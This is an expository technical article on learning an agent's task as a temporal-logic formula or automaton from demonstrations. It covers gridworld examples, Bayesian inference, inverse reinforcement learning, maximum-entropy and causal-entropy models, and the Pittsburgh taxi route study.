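# Inferring an agent's task as a temporal-logic formula from demonstrations

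## Demonstrations, rewards and temporal-logic formulas

Specification inference from demonstrations means working out what task an agent was attempting from a record of its behaviour, and stating that task as a logical formula or a small automaton. It is closely related to two older lines of research. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers also start from behaviour, but they look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step, and they assume the agent was trying to maximise the sum of those numbers. In grammatical inference, they look for an automaton, a simple machine that accepts some sequences and rejects others, and they usually start from sequences already marked as good or bad. Specification inference starts from unmarked behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and produces a formula or automaton, as in grammatical inference.

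The formulas come from temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about how things change over time. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, and roboticists later adopted it for tasks that involve order and memory. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes two ways to get a formula. An engineer can supply it, directly or through structured English, a graphical interface or a language model that translates ordinary sentences, or a program can learn it from examples of good (and possibly also bad) behaviour. The main argument for learning formulas is that people write them badly. *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte's 2022 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, calls writing them non-trivial even for domain experts. It adds that many systems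 have no written specification at all, so their behaviour is often the only clue to what anyone intended.

### The gridworld

Much of the work on this problem reuses an example introduced in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017). An agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid where some tiles are coloured. Red is lava, yellow is a charging station, blue is water and brown is a place to dry off. The agent must reach a yellow tile and must never touch a red one. If it steps on a blue tile, it must visit a brown tile before it goes to a yellow one.

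The tiles, the four moves and the probabilities of moving between tiles make up the *dynamics* of the example, written M. The probabilities matter because moves can fail. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a later, eight-by-eight version of the grid, with a wind that pushes the agent down with probability 1/32 whatever it does. A *trace*, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as "start here, choose left, land there, choose left, land there". A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation may include everything that has happened so far.

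The probability of a trace is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the agent's policy chose the action and the probability, given by the dynamics, that the action led to the next state. Suppose an agent picks among the four moves at random, chooses left twice, and slips downwards the second time. The probability of that trace is (1/4 × 31/32) × (1/4 × 1/32), or about 0.0019. An agent that always chooses left would produce the same trace with probability 31/32 × 1/32, or about 0.03. Most of what follows relies on comparing what different agents would probably have done in the same world.

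Adding a reward function to the dynamics gives a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The reward is usually *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward can express the lava rule by putting a large negative number on every red tile, but it can't express the drying rule. Suppose two agents reach the same charging tile by the same last move, one having stayed on dry ground and the other having waded through water without drying off. Only the second has broken the rule, but the current tile and action are identical, so any Markovian reward gives both agents the same value for that step. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, the rule needs two bits of history: whether the agent is wet, and whether it has ever charged while wet.

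An engineer who already knew the rule could add a "wet" flag to the state, and a Markovian reward would then be enough. But as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, a learner cannot know in advance which parts of the history matter, because it is still trying to infer the task. It could avoid guessing by copying the entire history into the state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the trace.

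### Formulas over finite traces

A *proposition* is a yes-or-no fact about a state. The gridworld has four (red, yellow, blue and brown), each true when the agent stands on a tile of that colour. In the logic, a trace is a list of positions, numbered from 0, each labelled with the propositions true there. A related language, signal temporal logic, works with real-valued measurements such as speed or distance instead of propositions.

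Pnueli's logic describes traces that never end, which suits an operating system better than an errand. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the version for traces that stop. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives not (¬), and (∧), or (∨) and implies (→), together with four temporal operators. For any formulas a and b:

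- *next* a holds at a position if there is a following position and a holds there;
- a *until* b holds at a position if b holds there or at some later position, and a holds at every position from the present one up to, but not including, that one;
- *eventually* a abbreviates "true until a", so a holds now or at some later position;
- *always* a abbreviates "not eventually not a", so a holds from now to the end.

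A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. In the example trace, an agent crosses a plain tile, steps in water, crosses another plain tile, dries off and charges. The table shows whether several formulas hold at each of these five positions. The formulas in the last two rows use operators that refer to earlier positions.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
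| Tile | plain | blue | plain | brown | yellow |
| next blue | true | false | false | false | false |
| eventually yellow | true | true | true | true | true |
| always ¬red | true | true | true | true | true |
| ¬yellow until brown | true | true | true | true | false |
| once blue | false | true | true | true | true |
| ¬blue since brown | false | false | false | true | true |

"Eventually yellow" holds at position 0 because it needs only one yellow tile, and there is one at position 4. "Always ¬red" also holds there because none of the five positions is red. "¬yellow until brown" holds at position 1, where the agent has just got wet, because there is a brown tile at position 3 and neither position 1 nor position 2 is yellow. If the agent had charged on a yellow tile at position 2, the formula would be false at position 1. It is false at position 4 because there is no brown tile from there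 to the end.

Some familiar patterns change meaning when a trace ends. "Next" is false at the last position, whatever formula follows it, because there is no next position. On an endless trace, "always eventually charge" requires a robot to keep returning to the charger forever, which is how engineers specify patrols. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace the same formula requires only that the last position be a charging tile. At the last position, "eventually charge" can be satisfied only by that position, and a charging tile there also satisfies it from every earlier position.

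The drying rule is easier to state backwards, from the moment of charging. Three operators look into the past. H a, *always so far*, holds if a has held at every position up to and including the present one. P a, *once*, holds if a holds now or held at some earlier position. And a S b, a *since* b, holds if b occurred at some point and a has held at every position after it. With these, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues write the rule as

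H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

The formula means that, at every moment so far, if the agent was charging and had ever been in water, then it had visited a drying tile and had not been back in the water since. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines operators of this sort. It evaluates a past-time formula at the last position of the trace, whereas a future-time formula is evaluated from the first.

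On the trace in the table, "yellow and once blue" is true only at position 4, where "¬blue since brown" is also true, so the agent has kept the rule. The whole task is the conjunction of this rule and two other requirements, H ¬red and P yellow.

In future-time operators, the drying rule is always(blue → ((¬yellow until brown) ∨ always ¬yellow)). The shorter formula always(blue → (¬yellow until brown)) is a different rule, because "until" requires the agent to reach a brown tile eventually. An agent that charges while dry, then steps in a puddle and stops would violate the shorter formula, although it never charged wet. Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to see, which gives some support to Vazquez-Chanlatte's remark about experts.

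### The same rule as an automaton

A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many memory states. It reads a trace one position at a time, moves between states by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the trace depending on the state it ends in. Three states are enough for the drying rule.

| Memory state | on blue | on brown | on yellow | on any other tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start, accepting) | wet | dry | dry | dry |
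| wet (accepting) | wet | dry | failed | wet |
| failed (rejecting) | failed | failed | failed | failed |

On the trace above, the machine passes through dry, wet, wet, dry and dry, and accepts. On the trace plain, blue, yellow, it passes through dry, wet and failed, and it can never leave the failed state. The three memory states encode the two bits of history described earlier, with one of the four combinations unused. Engineers call an automaton used this way a *monitor*, since it can run alongside the agent and track the status of the task. Reward machines, which give rewards as they change memory state, build on the same idea.

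A monitor for the whole task must also track whether the agent has charged. It needs five states, one for each combination of charged or not and wet or dry, plus a failed state for lava or charging while wet. The number of states in the smallest automaton for a task therefore measures how much memory the task needs, and Vazquez-Chanlatte makes this point in general form.

Every finite-trace formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) gives the known bounds on the automaton's size, which can be doubly exponential in the size of a future-time formula but is at most singly exponential in the size of a past-time one. The two kinds of formula express the same properties, but translating one into the other can increase its size exponentially.

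Automata can express more than finite-trace LTL formulas. De Giacomo and Vardi note that no such formula holds exactly on the traces of even length, but an automaton can recognise these traces by alternating between two states at each step. A search over automata therefore covers a strictly larger space than a search over formulas.

### Specifications as sets of traces

A formula and an automaton are two ways to write a *specification*, φ, which is the set of traces that count as doing the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia define it as a subset of all traces of some fixed length τ. "Not φ" is every trace outside the set. Doing two tasks at once means producing a trace that lies in both sets, so a robot that already has the rules about lava and charging can add the drying rule by intersecting the sets. The notation still matters in one respect, because the formula for "avoid lava" stays the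 same when somebody moves the lava, even though the set of traces that satisfy it changes.

There are far too many possible specifications to search them all. An eight-by-eight grid with four actions has 256 state-action pairs, which gives 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, ten-step sequences. The dynamics rule out nearly all of these, but any subset of the rest is a specification. The learner therefore needs a *hypothesis class*, written Φ, which is the set of specifications it considers. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues built theirs from a small grammar over the four colours, which gave 930 candidates after they removed the trivially false ones. Some candidates are odd, such as one that holds when the agent always gets wet before it enters lava. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues instead allowed every finite automaton over the colours, which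 is an infinite class.

### What a demonstration is

A *labelled example* is a trace together with a label for whether it satisfies the task. A hypothesis is consistent with a set of labelled examples if it accepts every trace labelled as satisfying the task and rejects every trace labelled as violating it. Many hypotheses can be consistent with the same examples. Vazquez-Chanlatte finds that 12 automata with two memory states and 2,243 with three are consistent with a set of six labelled strings over a three-letter alphabet.

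A *demonstration* is a trace produced by an agent attempting the task. It isn't labelled as a success or a failure, and the attempt may have failed, so the learner can't use the consistency test. If it treated every demonstration as a success, it would reject the true specification the first time the wind blew a competent agent into the lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues define the demonstrator's *competence*, p, as the probability that its policy produces a trace satisfying the specification. The learner knows neither the specification nor p.

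Demonstrations also make up for the missing label by recording the agent's choices. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia begin their paper with a drawing of an agent on a windy grid that tries to reach yellow and avoid red but never succeeds. A person who looks at the drawing can still tell what the agent was trying to do. The trace records the actions it chose as well as the tiles it landed on, and those actions show that it was heading for the yellow tile even where the wind carried it elsewhere. A label on the same trace would record only that the agent failed.

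The agent's behaviour reveals the drying rule in the same way. In the 2021 grid, the agent slips into the water, visits a brown drying tile and then heads downwards, although it could have taken a direct path to a charger. The detour takes extra steps, and an agent that only wanted to charge and avoid lava would have had no reason to make it. If the drying tile had been on the shortest path, the same visit would have revealed almost nothing. How much a demonstration reveals therefore depends on what else the agent could have done, which the learner can only judge if it knows the dynamics.

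A handful of demonstrations can be enough because Vazquez-Chanlatte's learner outputs a probability distribution over specifications, in the hope that it concentrates on the right one, instead of trying to identify that specification exactly. A classical result in grammatical inference is that no learner can identify an arbitrary regular language (a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises) from positive examples alone.

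### The inference problem

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia state the problem with four ingredients: the dynamics M, a collection of demonstrations X, a hypothesis class Φ, and a *prior*, which gives each specification in Φ a probability before the learner has seen any data. The solution is the specification in Φ that makes

Pr(X | M, φ) × Pr(φ)

as large as possible. The left factor is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent attempting φ in this world would have produced these demonstrations. The right factor is the prior. The set-up also assumes that the learner sees every state and action without error, and that somebody has already chosen the propositions.

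The product comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of data:

Pr(φ | X, M) = Pr(X | M, φ) × Pr(φ) ÷ Pr(X | M).

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the specification given the data. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one is most probable.

Some invented numbers for the detour show how Bayes' rule works. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses, the plain task (charge, avoid lava) and the same task with the drying rule added. It starts with belief 0.8 in the plain task, because it assumes simple tasks are more common, and 0.2 in the longer one. Suppose also that an agent with the plain task would make such a detour 5% of the time, and an agent with the drying rule 60% of the time. The products are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.25 and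 0.75. If a second, independent demonstration contains the same detour, belief in the drying rule rises to about 0.97. Belief in the plain task never reaches zero, because an agent without the drying rule can still cross a brown tile by chance.

No prior can give every member of an infinite class, such as all automata, the same probability, so any prior must favour some members over others. The usual choice is to favour short descriptions. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, a specification loses prior probability with each extra bit needed to write down its automaton. Without this preference, a learner could always explain its data perfectly with an elaborate specification that contains only the observed traces.

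The likelihood is the harder part. The 5% and 60% above were made up, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that the problem is ill-posed without a way to compute such numbers. Computing them requires a model of how an agent with a given task behaves, including how often it errs. The models in this literature are based on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty.

The *surprise* of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, so that rare outcomes have high surprise and certain ones have none. Entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes. For an agent at a fork that goes left with probability r and right with probability 1 − r, the entropy is

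−r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r).

With logarithms to base 2, surprise and entropy are measured in bits. If the agent is equally likely to go left or right, each outcome has a surprise of one bit and the entropy is 1, the highest possible with two outcomes. If it goes left nine times in ten, a left turn has a surprise of about 0.15 bits and a right turn about 3.3, and their average, weighted by probability, is an entropy of 0.47. If it always goes left, the entropy is 0. A modeller who knows nothing about the agent and chooses the distribution with the most entropy will therefore predict left and right with equal probability. If the modeller knows that the agent goes left nine times in ten, that fact fixes the distribution, because there are only two outcomes. But an agent on a grid might produce thousands of different traces, and a fact such as "it succeeds nine times in ten" leaves many distributions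 over them possible.

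## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers working on rewards were the first to face the problem of choosing among many distributions that fit the same data. In 2008, a group at Carnegie Mellon University proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, to resolve an ambiguity that had been clear since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. The models of behaviour used in specification inference derive from that proposal.

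### When a reward explains a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They start from a finite-state Markov decision process and a policy that the observer knows in full. Each state s has a reward R(s), and a reward received t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. To simplify the notation, the actions can always be renamed separately in each state so that the policy takes the same action, a₁, everywhere.

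Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁, and P_a the same table for some other action a. Let V list the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if, in every state, a₁ leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. The lecture slides of Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this step from the usual definition of optimality and write it as P₁V ≥ P_aV. Putting in the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition. For every other action a, and in every state,

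(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

A reward that is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere, always meets this condition. The agent then earns the same total reward whatever policy it follows, so every policy is optimal.

A world with two tiles shows how little the condition rules out. One tile is plain, the other is yellow, and the agent can reliably move to either at each step. If the agent always goes to yellow, the condition reduces to R(yellow) ≥ R(plain). Rewards of 1 for yellow and 0 for plain satisfy it, as do 100 and −3, or 0 and 0.

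Now suppose the agent goes to plain one time in ten. That policy is optimal only if both actions are equally good, so the two rewards must be equal. This one kind of mistake has ruled out every reward that is informative about the task.

*Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) describes two rules of thumb that Ng and Russell used to break the ties. First, they chose the reward that maximized the gap between the best action and the next best, with a limit on how large rewards could be. Second, they penalized large rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. Linear programming solves this problem efficiently. But Ng and Russell acknowledged that these rules are heuristics, which still assume that the agent acts optimally.

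### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Rewards are easier to infer if they depend on a few known quantities. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of *features*, f(s). For a car, these might include whether it has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features,

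θ·f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …,

with unknown weights θ. Adding up the features along a trace, with later steps discounted, gives the trace's feature totals f(ξ), and the reward of the whole trace is θ·f(ξ). An agent's expected reward therefore depends on its policy only through the average feature totals that the policy produces.

A learner can therefore earn the same expected reward as the demonstrator without knowing θ, by finding a policy that produces the same average totals. If the two lists of averages are only within a distance ε of each other, the expected rewards differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

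Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds a list of policies until one of them, or a mixture, comes close enough to the demonstrator's performance. It begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the widest margin falls to ε or less. At least one policy on the list then performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights, and a person can pick a policy by inspection. A program can also mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each attempt, in the proportions that bring the averages closest to the demonstrator's.

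The guarantee needs good estimates of the demonstrator's averages. With k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for it to hold with probability 1 − δ. Take four features, one for each colour in the gridworld, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The largest possible total reward is then 10. To come within 0.5 of the demonstrator, the formula asks for about 16,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case bound, but it is a long way from a handful.

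Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may not recover the true reward, and it doesn't determine a single policy either. If the demonstrators cross one blue tile per trace on average, a policy that always crosses exactly one matches them, and so does a policy that tosses a coin at the start and then crosses either two or none. Mixing any two policies this way gives averages between theirs, so there are usually infinitely many mixtures that match the demonstrators' average. They all earn the same reward, but an observer who wants the probability of a particular trace would get a different answer from each.

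### The distribution with the most entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the requirement to match features. Among the distributions that meet it, they chose the one with the highest entropy, following the principle of maximum entropy that the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. Any other choice would favour some traces over others without support from the data.

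Begin with a deterministic world, where each action always has the same result. The unknown is a probability P(ξ) for every possible trace. The problem is to maximise the entropy

−Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ)

subject to two constraints. The probabilities must sum to 1, and the average features Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) must equal f̃, the average over the demonstrations. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the features (one number per feature) and μ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ξ) to zero gives

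−ln P(ξ) − 1 + θ·f(ξ) + μ = 0,

and solving for P(ξ) gives

P(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ξ′)) over all traces ξ′.

The constant Z only makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivation did not assume a reward, but the multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ·f(ξ) is the reward of the trace ξ. Traces with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trace's probability by e, or about 2.7. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely.

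Suppose an agent can reach a charger by three routes, which cross zero, one and two blue tiles. Its demonstrations cross 0.5 blue tiles on average. The table gives three distributions over the routes that match this average.

| Distribution | No blue tiles | One | Two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never crosses two | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Never crosses exactly one | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.81 |
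| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 1.30 |

The weight on blue tiles in the last row is θ = −0.83, so each additional blue tile multiplies a route's probability by 0.43. The first two rows assign a route zero probability, although the average does not justify this.

Maximum entropy is also a cautious choice. The surprise of a trace, −ln P(ξ), equals ln Z − θ·f(ξ), so the average surprise depends only on the average features. A forecaster who uses the last row will therefore face an average surprise of 1.30 bits whatever the agent's true habits are, provided that the agent crosses half a blue tile on average, whereas a forecaster who uses the first row will face infinite surprise the first time the agent crosses two. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the general result as a game in which an adversary may choose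 the truth from among all the distributions consistent with the data. The maximum-entropy distribution has the smallest expected loss against this adversary.

To find θ, Ziebart and colleagues use a further fact about distributions of this form. The weights that solve the constrained problem are also the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ), and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

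f̃ − Σ P(ξ) f(ξ),

or observed features minus expected features. In the example, a learner that starts at θ = 0 expects one blue tile on average and observes half of one, so the gradient is −0.5. A step of that size takes θ to −0.5, where the expected number is 0.68. The next step takes θ to −0.68 and the expected number to 0.58, and the steps shrink until θ reaches −0.83 and the two averages agree. In a deterministic world the log-probability has a single peak, so climbing it can't get stuck in the wrong place.

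### Computing the expected features

The sum over all traces is difficult to compute directly. An agent with four moves has over a million action sequences of length ten, and each extra step multiplies the number by four. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the sequences by making two passes over the states, a technique also used with hidden Markov models.

The backward pass computes Z(s), the total weight of all the ways to continue from state s. It sets Z(s) to 1 everywhere and then repeatedly updates

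Z(s, a) = exp(θ·f(s)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′) and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The ratio Z(s, a)/Z(s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The forward pass starts with all the probability on the initial state and spreads it step by step, using these action probabilities and the dynamics. Adding up how much probability each state receives over all the steps gives the expected number of visits to it, and multiplying by the state's features gives the expected features. On the eight-by-eight grid, each step of each pass handles 256 state-action pairs, however long the traces are.

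A small road map from the paper illustrates the backward pass. Two roads leave town A. One goes straight to B, and the other forks into two roads that both reach B. All three routes have the same total reward, which we set to zero. Then Z is 1 at B, 2 at the fork and 3 at A. The agent takes the direct road with probability 1/3 and the forking road with probability 2/3, so each route has probability 1/3.

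Earlier models, including those that compute Bayesian posteriors over rewards, set the probabilities one junction at a time. They make the probability of an action proportional to exp Q\*(s, a), where Q\* is the total reward of taking that action and then behaving optimally. At A the two roads have the same Q\*, so the direct route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The probabilities differ on the way back from B to A, although the roads are the same. Ziebart and colleagues object that under such a model the most rewarding behaviour may not be the most probable. Whether that is a fault depends on the agent, since a driver who chooses at each junction without counting the routes beyond it would behave as the earlier models predict.

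### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered 12 weeks, more than 3,000 hours of driving and more than 100,000 miles. They modeled the road network as a deterministic Markov decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. Each trip's destination was a state where costs stop. The features were 22 counts, such as miles of road of each type and speed, and the number of turns of each kind.

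The researchers split the records into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the models to a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end. To save time, the maximum-entropy model considered only a class of reasonably good routes.

| Model | Route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log-probability of the routes |
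|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction-by-junction model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Junction-by-junction model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the best alternative by only one percentage point at predicting the single most likely route. But if the log-probabilities use natural logarithms, it gave the routes drivers took almost three times as much probability, on a typical trip, as the junction-by-junction model did. These probabilities matter more than the single best guess to an observer who wants to compare explanations of behaviour.

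The same model can infer where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination after part of a trip from A to B is proportional to

Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination) × prior probability of the destination.

The ratio falls when the driver's route so far is an inefficient way to reach that destination. In one example with five possible destinations, a driver heads west, which would be a very inefficient way to start a trip to any of the three eastern ones. Nearly all the probability goes to the two western destinations, and the split between them depends mostly on the prior. This method already infers a task from unlabelled behaviour, but its candidates are a small set of goals instead of formulas.

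### What goes wrong when luck matters

On a road network, a driver who turns left goes left, but in the windy gridworld a move may fail. For such worlds Ziebart and colleagues multiply the weight of each trace by the probabilities of its chance outcomes:

P(ξ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ξ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(θ),

where the product runs over the steps of the trace. They reached this formula by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that it is the exact solution to a slightly different problem. Among all the distributions over traces that match the features, it is the one closest to the dynamics, with closeness measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average extra surprise from using one distribution in place of another).

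A distribution over traces combines the agent's choices with chance events in the environment. This is a problem because the factor exp(θ·f(ξ)) raises the probability of a high-reward trace whether the reward came from a good decision or from a lucky gust of wind.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and a gamble, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The reward is λ = 10 for success and 0 for failure. Either action can succeed or fail, so there are four possible traces.

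| Trace | Probability of the outcome | exp(reward) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, succeeds | 0.5 | 22,026 | 11,013 |
| Safe, fails | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, succeeds | 0.1 | 22,026 | 2,203 |
| Gamble, fails | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The weights for the safe action add up to about 11,014 and those for the gamble to about 2,204, so the agent in this model prefers the safe action by only 5 to 1. Raising λ doesn't help, because once success is valuable enough, the failures contribute almost nothing and the ratio settles at 0.5/0.1. The model also changes the gamble's odds. The trace in which the gamble succeeds accounts for about 2,203 of the gamble's total weight of 2,204, so the gamble almost never fails in this distribution.

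This distorts what an observer infers. For example, a demonstrator who always takes the safe action succeeds half the time. The learner has one feature, success, and looks for a λ that makes the model succeed half the time too. The exact solution is λ = 0.85, where the model agent takes the gamble 40% of the time. The distribution matches the success rate only because it gives both actions a higher chance of success than they really have. A robot that copied this policy would succeed in 34% of its attempts, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that matching the features means matching the performance no longer holds.

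The published two-pass algorithm fails in a different way on the same problem. Its backward pass tilts the transition probabilities toward high reward, but its forward pass uses the real ones. Even with an enormous λ, the policy takes the safe action five times in six and succeeds 43% of the time, so the gradient never reaches zero and λ grows without limit. Snoswell and colleagues point out that the algorithm only approximates the expected features when transitions are random, and say that Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact replacement sums the weights of all the ways to reach a step, then multiplies by the weight of the step and the summed weights of all the ways to continue. In their experiments it recovered rewards better than the approximate versions, and they also ran it on a large set of real driving data. It computes the path distribution correctly, but that distribution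 still tilts the transition probabilities toward high reward.

### Causal entropy

Brian Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey, all members of the 2008 group, published a repair in 2010. They measure the uncertainty in the agent's choices alone, each judged by what the agent could have known when it made it. This is the *causal entropy* of a policy π, the average over traces of

−Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

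with the sum running over the steps t. Gleave and Toyer show how it relates to the entropy of whole traces, which splits into two parts: the causal entropy, and the entropy of the world's transitions. Anyone who maximises the total is therefore rewarding the agent for making the world unpredictable as well as for keeping its own options open. In the example, the safe action's outcome has an entropy of one bit and the gamble's has 0.47. An action that succeeded with certainty would get no such bonus, and an agent under this model would have a reason to avoid it that has nothing to do with the task.

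The new problem is to find the policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the same features. The multipliers θ are again reward weights. For fixed θ, the modeller can find the policy with the largest expected reward plus causal entropy by working backwards from the final time step.

At the last decision, suppose that action a is worth Q(a). The modeller wants the probabilities π(a) that maximise

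Σ π(a)Q(a) − Σ π(a) ln π(a).

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1, makes π(a) proportional to exp Q(a). Putting these probabilities back into the expression gives a maximum of ln Σ exp Q(a). That number is the value of being in the state, and the decision before it can use it in the same way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia write the result for all steps as

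ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),
Q(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),
V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum in the second line runs over next states and the sum in the third over actions. This is the *soft Bellman recursion*. The ordinary Bellman recursion, which finds optimal policies, has a maximum over actions in the third line. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a softened maximum. It always lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions, so with four actions it exceeds the true maximum by at most 1.39. When rewards are large, that difference hardly matters and the agent is close to optimal. When they are all zero, it moves at random. If the reward consists of one feature with weight λ, as in the example, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call λ the agent's rationality coefficient.

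Q is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the safe action and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the gamble. The agent is therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to choose the safe action as the gamble, and this ratio keeps growing as λ increases.

| λ | Safe to gamble, path distribution | Gamble's success rate within the path distribution | Safe to gamble, causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 23% | 1.5 |
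| 5 | 4.7 | 94% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 99.96% | 55 |
| 20 | 5.0 | nearly 100% | 2,981 |

The two models agree when the agent is nearly random and diverge as it becomes more competent. This is a problem for the path distribution, because demonstrators are usually competent. The demonstrator who always takes the safe action is also no longer a problem under the causal model. There, the success rate approaches one half only when λ is very large, because the agent then chooses the safe action nearly every time.

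Written as recursions, the models differ in a single term. Taking logarithms in the backward pass of the 2008 algorithm gives

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′),

where the causal version has the plain average Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The path-based formula applies the softened maximum to the world's outcomes as well as to the agent's actions, as if the agent had some say in the weather. In the example it values the gamble at 7.70 instead of 1, and the safe action at 9.31 instead of 5. If every action has only one possible result, the two formulas coincide. The taxi results, which come from a deterministic road network, would therefore have been the same under either model.

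Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain the difference another way. An observer should expect the causal policy if whole policies, rather than traces, have probabilities proportional to the exponential of their expected reward. "Always safe" has an expected reward of 5 and "always gamble" has 1, so their probabilities are in the ratio e⁵ to e¹.

The recursion also accounts for a second attempt, which the agent gets only if the first fails. The value of the second attempt is V = ln(e⁵ + e¹) = 5.02. On the first attempt, the safe action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5.02 = 7.51, and the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.02 = 5.52. The agent prefers the safe action by about 7 to 1, down from 55 to 1 with a single attempt, because it can try again after a failure. An observer should therefore infer less from a gamble on the first attempt than from one on the last. The path distribution gives 1.25 to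 1 here, so it would hardly distinguish a careful agent from a careless one.

This matters for the windy gridworld, where the agent can correct its course after the wind moves it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia object that the path-based model discounts the chance of slipping, so it does not predict that an agent will correct its path after slipping once.

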